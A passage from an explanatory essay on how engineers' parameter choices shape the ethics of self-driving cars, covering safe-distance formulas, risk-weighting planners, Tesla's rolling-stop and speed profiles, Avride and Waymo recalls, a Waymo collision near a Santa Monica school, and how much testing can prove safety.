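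They also prove that a car responding this way never hits the car in front, provided that the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for cars travelling one behind the other, using a program that checks mathematical proofs, and extends the proof to working code. Such a proof is valuable because it covers situations that no test team has thought of. But it assumes the parameter values, and it would still be valid with a b_min that no real car could achieve.

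Setting the parameters partly means deciding how much caution is workable in traffic. If engineers set b_max extremely high, the car must allow for the one in front stopping instantly, and the gap in the example grows to 65.4 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into a space that size. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and argue that regulation should fix the values, since they determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of the same rules in formal logic, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. That supports having a public body set the values, though a gap that suits drivers in Munich may not suit those in Naples.

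### Whose risk counts, and for how much?

A longer following distance makes both cars safer, but other manoeuvres reduce the risk to one person by increasing it for another. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic, so its planner needs a way to compare the two risks.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes the comparison explicitly. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user nearby. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate uses the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the harm estimate to American crash records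 and deliberately left out age and gender.

The planner then rules out any path whose risk exceeds a limit, the *maximum acceptable risk*, as long as an acceptable path remains. In the paper's example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would be too risky. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and chooses the path with the lowest risk.

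When there are acceptable paths, the planner adds up their costs for risk, comfort and progress. The risk cost combines four principles:

- The *Bayes* principle counts the average risk across all road users.
- The *equality* principle counts how far their risks differ.
- The *maximin* principle counts the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The *responsibility* principle gives a discount on the risk to people who helped to create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

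The discount is never total, so the planner always gives some weight to the safety of a pedestrian who runs into the road.

The weights can change which path the planner chooses. Suppose, for illustration, that one path gives a cyclist a risk of 40 units and the passenger 10, while another gives the cyclist 20 and the passenger 35. A planner that counted only the average risk would take the first path, which averages 25 units against 27.5 for the second. But the gap between the two people's risks is 30 units on the first path and 15 on the second. If the equality principle has more than a sixth of the weight of the Bayes principle, the planner switches to the second path, and the passenger carries more of the risk.

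Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others deliberately made dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for every group. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the car, and it reduced their risk by more than it increased the car's.

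The simulated collisions are less consistent with this. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists seems to have been about the same under the ethical and the selfish planner, which the paper attributes to imprecise risk estimates and a small number of accidents. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, as a real cyclist might by wobbling when it comes close, so the simulations couldn't test the responsibility principle.

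*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) questions the normal practice of calculating risk as it appears from the car. A cyclist who can't tell what the car is about to do faces a different risk. When a planner in the study calculated risk from other road users' positions, the results generally differed, and the car drove conservatively when its plans were hard for others to predict. A fair set of weights may therefore produce unfair results if the risk estimates reflect only one point of view.

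The tests used equal weights for illustration. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the actual weights, but they also want users to have some choice. These aims may conflict because, as they point out, passengers have an incentive to choose a car that protects them by putting everyone else at greater risk.

### Scoring manoeuvres by people's reasons

Researchers at Delft have tried to connect such weights directly to the tracking condition, which requires a car's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) scores each possible path by how well it serves the people with a stake in it. Its example comes from a real case where a supervised Tesla stayed behind a cyclist because double solid lines prohibited overtaking.

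In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough room and doesn't want a car following closely. Each gives a path a score between 0 and 1 at every moment. The framework averages each person's scores over the path, multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results. When the total for the car's current behaviour drops below 0.7, the framework searches for alternatives.

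The simulation compared four paths. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Small changes to the weights could abruptly change which path scored highest.

The method is meant to respect people's reasons, so its recommendation to squeeze past a cyclist seems odd. The way the scores fall probably explains much of it. Each score falls at the same rate, 0.2 per metre or per second. If distances are in metres, crossing the line by one metre, or passing one metre too close, reduces the relevant score by 18 per cent. Waiting behind the cyclist for one second too long also reduces it by 18 per cent, and ten seconds by 86 per cent. Waiting lowers both the driver's score and the cyclist's. The researchers gave all three people equal weight, but because they also used the same rate for metres and seconds, a long wait lowered the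 scores far more than a small crossing of the line.

The framework also multiplies the total by a *balance* factor, which shrinks as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. This is meant to prevent a company from ignoring cyclists altogether. But for any given set of weights, the factor is the same for every path, so it can't change how the paths rank unless it reduces every score to zero. It matters only when someone compares different sets of weights, or compares a score with a fixed threshold such as 0.7.

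Suryana and colleagues say that the framework doesn't endorse breaking the law or determine the right weights. They also admit that a police officer may see a traffic rule as something you either obey or break. An official who sees it that way wants a hard limit, which no weight can fully provide.

The most promising use may be in inspection, where regulators could work backwards from the paths a car takes to the weights that would explain them, without seeing the company's source code. Many different weights can produce the same path, so regulators would learn only a range of possible priorities from each manoeuvre and would need many manoeuvres to narrow it.

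### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars go through stop signs without stopping. The cars were running a test version of Full Self-Driving, which despite its name is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, lists seven conditions for a "rolling stop":

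- The driver had enabled the function in the profile settings.
- The junction was an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction must stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists either.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

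If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Few published documents show so clearly what a developer decided in advance. People at Tesla chose to let the car break a traffic law, and they specified how fast and where. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* described three personality profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, and the last two permitted rolling stops.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and used a software update to disable the function that let them roll through stop signs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that there were "no safety issues" and that the car merely slowed to about 2 mph and went on if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, but this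 is hard to interpret because the recall report gives no count of how often cars used it.

Many human drivers roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is the best argument for Tesla's setting that let its cars do the same. But a driver who does this makes the decision once and risks a fine, whereas Tesla's engineers made it for every car that had the setting on. They also relied on the software to detect a child on the pavement when the car was allowed not to stop.

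The behaviour continued after Tesla removed the rolling-stop function. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same system, and the regulator's examples of unsafe driving again included failing to come to a complete stop, Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called Mad Max, and within a day people had seen cars using it roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit by more than 15 mph, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an engineer had permitted this or the software had learned it in training. Tesla could remove the 2020 rolling stop in one update because it was a separate function with its own conditions, but if the software learned the behaviour, there may be no separate function to remove.

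Tesla's profiles have also replaced a speed setting that drivers used to control. In the spring of 2025, drivers could still set how far above the speed limit the car could go, as a percentage, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual. After version 14 of the software arrived that October, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel changed the profile instead of a precise speed, and more assertive profiles had higher maximum speeds, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*.

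Tesla's FSD now has five profiles in the United States. According to a 2026 edition of the manual, Sloth stays under the speed limit, Chill prefers slower lanes, and Standard matches the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still and changes lanes even more often. Sloth is the default. The descriptions don't specify how far above the limit the car will go, so a driver finds out by trying. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* (Larry's World) reports that the car went up to 75 mph in a 65 zone on an open freeway with Hurry selected. A frustrated owner wrote in Electrek (2026) that presets are not the same as control.

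The driver is still legally responsible. When NHTSA asked Tesla about Mad Max, the agency said that the human behind the wheel must comply with all traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). It had just opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. Police in Parker told a driver the same thing after catching him doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone in August 2026, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. He could have braked or chosen Sloth, so blaming him isn't unreasonable. But owners are now responsible for speeds they can't set precisely, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that nobody should have more responsibility than authority.

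Governments influence these settings too. In 2026 the Dutch manual, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, still listed a speed offset, along with a quiz that drivers had to pass before they could use the system. *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports that Tesla has promised its cars will go no more than 10 per cent over the speed limit as it seeks approval across the European Union.

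Tesla's robotaxis have no driver who could choose the Sloth speed profile. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) of 9 October records a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos as evidence. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, and NHTSA began by considering whether to grant it, a step that comes before any investigation. If the allegation is true, responsibility lies with whoever at Tesla set the cars' speed near schools or failed to check it, not with the passengers.

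### Avride's lane changes

Avride operates robotaxis in Dallas through Uber's app. Its cars have an automated driving system (ADS), but during the period in question a trained safety operator sat in the driver's seat. In a supervised Tesla, by contrast, the supervisor is a customer.

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's fleet of about 200 vehicles after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to the agency's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped ones, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. NHTSA was investigating because this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", and it had not yet reached a conclusion. Carrier Management (2026) reported Avride's reply that most of the cars were moving slowly, that other road users had set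 off many of the crashes, and that it had made changes in response to each one.

An assertive car and an incompetent one look alike on video but need different repairs. If a car accepts a half-metre gap because its engineers allowed half a metre, the parameter is wrong and they can change it. But the parameter may be sensible if the car wrongly measured the half-metre gap as two metres.

In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles, and its explanation suggests misjudgement by the software. The system could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which the company submitted to NHTSA. A rule that restrains the car when the software's confidence is low doesn't help if that confidence is high and the manoeuvre is wrong. Avride instead added hard limits, which restricted the lanes a car could move into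 and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict, although the second limit still depends on the software's ability to detect conflicts.

Avride had released these updates between January and March and finished installing them in April, before the investigation began. Avride also admits in the recall report that the cars could swerve too suddenly for the operator to prevent a collision. Having a person in the driver's seat therefore gave less protection than it appeared to. In July, Avride began installing an update that warns the operator of a likely collision.

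NHTSA's opening document listed only one alleged minor injury. *Government Questions Avride Crash Reports About Injuries* reports that the agency has since opened a separate inquiry into whether Avride left injuries out of its crash reports, so that figure may be too low.

### What the settings don't cover

Every parameter depends on how the software perceives the street, and that perception can be wrong. Tesla's rolling stop required that the car had detected no pedestrians, but the car could have missed one. The safe-distance formula has the same weakness. If the sensors measure a gap of 41 metres when the true gap is 30, the car in the worked example will keep its speed, and the planner will have followed its rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately for this reason, and propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect any object.

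A car may detect something accurately but lose track of it too soon. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo announced a recall in November 2026 after one of its cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then collided with something when the officer was briefly hidden from view. A person would have assumed that the officer was still there.

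Rules can also conflict with each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a reasonable-sounding requirement that a car speed up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. They worded their definitions to avoid such contradictions, so that a car can work out a limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. A company that adds a rule after each incident has no assurance that its rules are compatible. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and a test team would have to look for traffic situations in which each pair conflicts.

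The hardest cases are those that nobody wrote a rule for. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph. The company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles and tightened its weather restrictions, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Waymo had expected to fix the software without interrupting service, but it suspended rides in six cities after videos showed two more of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta.

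A cost function doesn't solve this problem, because it adds up only the dangers that developers built the software to estimate. It can score any path the planner generates, even one through a scene they never imagined, but if they didn't include deep water, a flooded road with no traffic may get the same score as a dry one.

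## Why do choices made before the drive carry moral weight?

Philosophers writing about the ethics of driverless cars first focused on emergencies. They adapted the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment that goes back to a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot. In its best-known version, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the car version, the brakes fail and the software must choose between hitting several pedestrians and swerving, which would kill the passenger. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people around the world chose whom such a car should spare, and their answers differed between cultures.

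Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, think it is a mistake to treat emergencies like this, where a line of code might settle who dies, as the main moral problem. The bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, whereas a car's software has only uncertain estimates of where people are and what they will do next. The software would also have to tell one kind of person from another reliably, and the law forbids valuing lives by age or status anyway. The paper cites an engineering argument that a car should use early signs of danger to adjust its driving so that it doesn't arrive at the dilemma unprepared, which would mean that the decision that matters comes before the emergency.

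Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), arguing that an unrealistic case can help us work out which considerations count. That seems fair, but a developer who had settled every trolley case would still have to choose how fast a car should approach a blind corner.

Johannes Himmelreich discusses such choices in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), which is about what he calls mundane situations. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues examine two such situations: approaching a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility, and turning left in front of oncoming traffic. Cars do both all the time, usually without anyone getting hurt, so the choice of how cautiously to do them can look purely technical.

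### One setting in thousands of cars

NHTSA (2026) estimated in January that 3,067 Waymo cars were running the company's fifth-generation driving system. If engineers change that system to drive slightly faster past hidden crossings, all of those cars will do so.

Suppose the extra speed causes one more serious injury in every ten million trips. Somebody who makes a thousand trips a year could drive that way for a lifetime and almost certainly never hurt anyone because of it. A company that makes 500,000 trips a week makes 26 million a year, so it should expect two or three more serious injuries annually. The risk per trip is the same, but only the driver can reasonably hope that the extra speed will never injure anyone.

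Human drivers differ from each other, and Suryana and colleagues point out that they make these trade-offs intuitively and case by case, while a developer has to encode them across all its vehicles. The developer is therefore more like an official who sets speed limits than like a driver. Both know that higher speeds will probably mean more deaths. But we expect the official to give public reasons for raising a limit, and voters can remove the people who appointed her, whereas a robotaxi company can make its cars faster overnight without explaining the change to people who live on the route.

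Foreseeing a statistical harm is different from choosing a victim, which is a good reason to stop describing robotaxis as machines that decide who dies. The engineers who accept two or three more injuries a year don't want anybody to get hurt and don't know who it will be, but they can still be at fault. A bus company that skips brake inspections to save money doesn't choose a victim either, and we still blame it when a bus fails to stop. The appropriate charge is negligence or recklessness, and whether it is justified depends on what the company gained by taking the risk and how easily it could have avoided it.

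Robotaxis don't spread risk evenly, which weakens another argument he might make, that nobody has much to complain about because each person's extra risk is tiny. A child whose school is on a popular route meets them every morning, while somebody in a suburb outside the service area never does.

Scale also multiplies the benefits of improvements. An update that prevents one injury in ten million trips avoids as many injuries across the fleet as the faster setting causes, so developers have a strong reason to look for small gains that no individual driver would bother with.

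### Time to think

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids make a different argument in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). A driver who sees a child run out has perhaps a second to react, so we tend to excuse her if she swerves the wrong way. The people who design a car's behaviour don't have that excuse, because they have months to study crash records, run simulations, consult lawyers and argue with each other. They also have far more options than the bystander in the trolley problem, who has only two, since they can change the speed, the route, the sensors or the launch date.

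Holstein and colleagues give the example of a company that might choose a sensor because it is cheap, even though a more expensive one would substantially improve the car's decisions. When they wrote, lidar was very expensive but gave good data in many kinds of weather, while cameras did worse in rain. Companies don't have to choose sensors in a hurry, so if a car misses a pedestrian in the rain because its maker wanted to save money, the maker's choice was deliberate.

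But time only helps people who can use it to learn something useful. Developers know less than a driver about a particular street but more about streets in general. A driver passing a line of stopped cars outside a school can see the children, but she doesn't know how often a child runs out from a line like that. A company with records of millions of trips could estimate it.

Even so, developers may not know how a parameter affects outcomes. Programming cars to pass parked vehicles more slowly, for example, could lead impatient drivers behind them to overtake, and the new danger might cancel out the benefit. Serious injuries are also rare enough that the effect of a small change could take years to show up in crash figures.

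How far this ignorance excuses the engineers depends on what they could have found out and whether they tried. If they replayed thousands of recorded scenes with the new setting and found no problem, we would blame them less for a harm that nobody foresaw. If they could have done this and didn't bother, they chose to remain ignorant. The argument for blaming them is weaker when nobody could have found the problem, as may happen with a car whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Even then, the company can think at length about whether to put a car it can't predict on the road.

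### Moving risk from one person to another

The engineer Noah Goodall argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that we should treat the ethics of automated driving as risk management. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, later called it a *statistical trolley dilemma* when a whole fleet shifts risk from one group to another.

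If a fleet's cars pass close to cyclists, they might seriously injure ten cyclists and two passengers a year. If engineers made the cars move further out, towards oncoming traffic, the figures might be six cyclists and five passengers. No car has to choose between a particular cyclist and a particular passenger, but over a year four fewer cyclists and three more passengers would be seriously injured under the new setting, and the engineers could know this when they choose it.

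The total falls by one, which is a reason to make the change, but people may disagree about whether the total is what matters. Passengers chose the ride and benefit from it, while the cyclists never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi. But passengers have also paid the company to carry them safely.

Companies also have a commercial interest in whom their cars protect. Suryana and colleagues cite a study in which participants favoured cars programmed to protect their occupants regardless of the consequences. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare the problem to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some large vehicles, which protect the vehicle but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. Buyers liked them, and regulators had to intervene to protect people outside the vehicle.

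This argument covers fewer decisions than the other two, because some decisions, such as fitting better brakes, make almost everyone safer without shifting risk onto anyone. It also doesn't show which distribution of risk is fair. But when a setting does shift risk between people, the developer can't avoid the issue by ignoring it, because a car has to be somewhere in its lane and every position is safer for some people than for others.

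### Eighteen experts and a slow cyclist

Suryana and colleagues wanted to know which reasons should guide a car in situations like these. They contacted 35 people who work on automated vehicles and interviewed the 18 who agreed, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The paper's text mentions seven countries, but its participant table lists only the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. The online interviews were planned to last 45 to 60 minutes. Participants worked through a questionnaire at their own pace while the researcher mostly listened.

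The researchers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. They divided the answers into individual statements, coded them independently, then met to resolve disagreements. They identified 13 categories of reasons, including obeying the law, reducing risk, fairness, efficiency, passenger comfort, emissions and local custom.

They also placed the reasons on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of near and distant reasons, where the same reason could appear at several points. Obeying traffic law, for instance, appeared as a duty to society, a way of driving predictably, and a requirement to log any red light that a car runs. Lawmakers and the public mostly appeared at the distant end and nearby road users at the near end, while designers appeared all along the scale.

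Some answers dealt directly with hidden pedestrians. One expert wanted the car to leave extra room when something blocks its view, and to take precautions even when a pedestrian's presence is uncertain. Another wanted lower speeds in pedestrian areas. A third warned that a car that stops and yields too often disrupts traffic and frustrates other drivers.

The participants then watched a video of a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double solid line, the same kind of case the scoring framework covered. The car's passenger had an important meeting. The researchers asked participants what everyone on the road would do next, and why.

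Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several others expected a human driver to take control and overtake, which couldn't happen in a robotaxi. When participants volunteered what the car *should* do, only one, the sole specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind. Several said it should overtake even if it had to cross the line. They thought a slow car would hold up traffic and could create new dangers, and that cyclists feel uneasy with a car close behind them. Participants therefore gave safety as a reason for both choices. One expert thought staying behind avoided a risky manoeuvre, and another thought overtaking prevented disruption that could cause a crash.

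Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews:

- The car must always put safety first.
- When strict obedience to the law gets in the way of legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided that this is fully safe.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it needs a justification and clear limits.

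The guidelines are sensible, but they offer the least help with the cases that make everyday driving difficult. Overtaking a cyclist and staying behind one both carry some risk. One of the experts observed that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move. A developer who puts safety first still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and for whom.

The evidence for the second guideline is also thin. The questions about the video asked for predictions, so views on what the car should do came only from participants who volunteered them. The researchers found their first participants through their own professional networks and interviewed experts on automated vehicles, not a sample of cyclists. People who cycle to work might feel differently about a robotaxi that crosses a solid line to pass them.

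### A collision outside a school

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, passing between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight, according to the preliminary findings of the federal board that investigates transport accidents (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

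In a statement that appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo described the crash as a demonstration of the car's safety benefits. The company said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the child, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both impact speeds are right, the car's braking made a large difference, because impact energy rises with the square of speed and would have been more than five times as great at 14 mph. But both come from Waymo, and the NTSB has confirmed only the initial 17 mph and has given no speed for the impact.

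Waymo's comparison concerns how well the car reacted once the girl appeared. It leaves open whether the car should have been going at 17 mph in the first place, and some school physics shows how much that could matter. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* can stop within a distance *d* from any speed up to *v*, where

v² = 2·a·d

When a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, the square of its initial speed minus the square of its final speed equals 2ad. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so 2ad is 17² − 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car approaching at 15.9 mph, only about 1 mph slower, would have stopped just short of the girl with the same braking over the same distance. The table applies the same calculation to other speeds.

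| Speed of approach | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops before reaching her |
| 16 mph | 1.7 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph |

This illustration is idealised and does not reconstruct the crash. It treats Waymo's "under 6 mph" as exactly 6 mph and assumes the car would have braked equally hard from any speed. A slower car would also have reached that spot a moment later, when the girl would have been somewhere else.

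The speed limit there was 25 mph, so the last row is to Waymo's credit. A driver going 25 mph who braked as well as the robotaxi would have hit the girl at about 19 mph. It's unclear whether Waymo had chosen 17 mph for a street like this or the car had just reached that speed after its turn.

The speed limit rose from 15 mph about 40 feet before the crash site. The car could have obeyed both limits, because a car that accelerates gently, at 1 metre per second squared, goes from 15 to 17 mph in about 21 feet. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) is therefore wrong to conclude from the lower limit that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash.

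Even if the car obeyed the limit, that may not have been enough. Children also get out of cars beyond the 15 mph zone, and the queue at the school that morning reached past it. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. The agency said it would examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones and nearby streets. It asked Waymo in writing how the company identifies and maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in them, and how many times each car had driven through one. Most of these questions are about work that people did before 23 January.

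According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said that the car had performed exactly as planned, which answers the suspicion that something broke. But if the approach speed was part of the plan, whoever made the plan has to justify that speed, and the car's good braking doesn't justify it. One way to apply the tracking condition is to check whether the car would have driven down 24th Street at the same speed on a Sunday, with the school closed and nobody about. If so, it wasn't adjusting its speed for the children.

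Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. A court might give her behaviour some weight, but it matters less for what developers should plan for, since nine-year-olds run into the road often enough that cities lower speed limits outside schools.

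Neither federal agency seems to have announced a conclusion by late 2026. The NTSB was still working out the probable cause in March, and in November The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's investigation without giving a result.

### What caution costs

Making robotaxis slower can cause harm, even if driving one mile per hour slower could have prevented the collision. As the experts' worries about the cyclist show, a car that hesitates too long can cause the kind of accident that hesitating is meant to prevent. Passengers who find robotaxis too slow may also go back to driving themselves, which could increase the number of injuries overall if robotaxis are safer than those people's own driving.

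Developers should therefore consider the drawbacks of caution along with its benefits, and these drawbacks vary widely from place to place. Staying behind a cyclist on a long road might take ten minutes. Driving 100 metres past a school at 15 mph takes less than two seconds longer than at 17 mph. If each of a fleet's 26 million trips a year passed one school, the delay would add up to roughly 12,600 hours of passengers' time, though each passenger's share would be too short to notice. The company would have to weigh those hours against the chance of hitting a child, which is a moral choice, though probably not a hard one.

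## How do testing and deployment decisions exercise control?

To weigh a short delay against the chance of hitting a child, a company needs an estimate of that chance before its cars drive past a school. Testing provides one. People at the company then decide whether the estimate is good enough to release the software, and on which roads.

### What each kind of test can show

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists three basic types of testing: simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. Most of the road testing up to then had a trained operator in the driver's seat, and driverless operation came later.

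In a simulation, the software drives through a computer model of a street. Engineers can have a pedestrian step out from behind the same van ten thousand times, at slightly different moments, and repeat the test after every update without hurting anyone. But they can simulate only scenes they have recorded or imagined, and the simulated pedestrian moves as programmed.

Tests on a closed track use real brakes, tyres and sensors, so they can show whether the car stops on wet tarmac in the distance the simulation predicted. But each scene takes time to stage, so track tests cover far fewer scenes than simulation does.

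Testing on public roads exposes a car to situations its developers didn't anticipate. An operator can prevent many of the resulting crashes, but operators can also fail, as one did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. When an operator does take over, nobody sees what the car would have done, but developers can simulate it. Waymo's Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, count collisions from such simulations along with real ones when they predict a new version's crash rate.

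Only driverless operation tests the whole service, including what a car does when it cannot interpret a situation and nobody is in the front seat, but the public shares the risk of this testing.

A test also needs a pass mark. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes checking fixed rules first, so that a car that breaks one fails regardless of its other results. If the car passes, assessors estimate how likely its remaining failures are and how much harm they would do, then decide whether that risk is tolerable. The scenarios are only a sample, so whoever picks them influences the result. For example, a car that can't recognise a flooded road can still pass if none of the scenarios includes one.

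### How many miles would it take?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive for their record to prove them safe. *Driving to Safety* compared the vehicles with human drivers, whose rate it put at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

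Suppose deaths happen at random, at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is

e^(−r·n)

The test should be long enough that cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without a death. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln 0.05 / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for more than 12 years without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Ten thousand cars would need six weeks, but a company with that many cars on the road has already decided to deploy them.

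By the same method, a single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars have 20 per cent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers takes roughly 5 billion miles. The test needs that distance because the fleet would then have about 43 deaths where human drivers would have 54, and a smaller difference could easily be luck.

The number of miles a robotaxi must drive to pass also depends on which human death rate it is compared with. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Using the higher rate instead of the lower one reduces the required distance from 272 million miles to 214 million.

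All these figures assume that the cars run the same software throughout, that they drive on the kind of roads they will later use, and that one death doesn't make another more likely. The last assumption may not hold for a fleet, since every car that receives a faulty update has the same fault.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. By then it had been carrying the public for more than five years and had changed its software repeatedly. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Minor crashes can be compared sooner because there are more of them, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of deaths.

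Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Whoever releases the software therefore does so without knowing its death rate, and needs other grounds for thinking it is safe enough.

### Making the case for release

Many developers set out their grounds for deployment in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products now in its third edition, describes what such an argument should cover but doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

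A safety case might start with the claim that the cars can carry passengers around a certain city at night. A supporting claim would be that the cars detect pedestrians in the dark, and the evidence for that might be track tests. A good reviewer then looks for a reason why the claim could be false even though the test results are accurate, such as every dummy on the track having worn a light-coloured coat.

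Waymo's safety case has twelve branches, one for each of the criteria that Favarò and colleagues published. The table gives them in plain words.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Harm that faults, design weaknesses or foreseeable misuse could cause |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and with what effect |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement |
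| Collision avoidance | How the car copes when other road users create a conflict |
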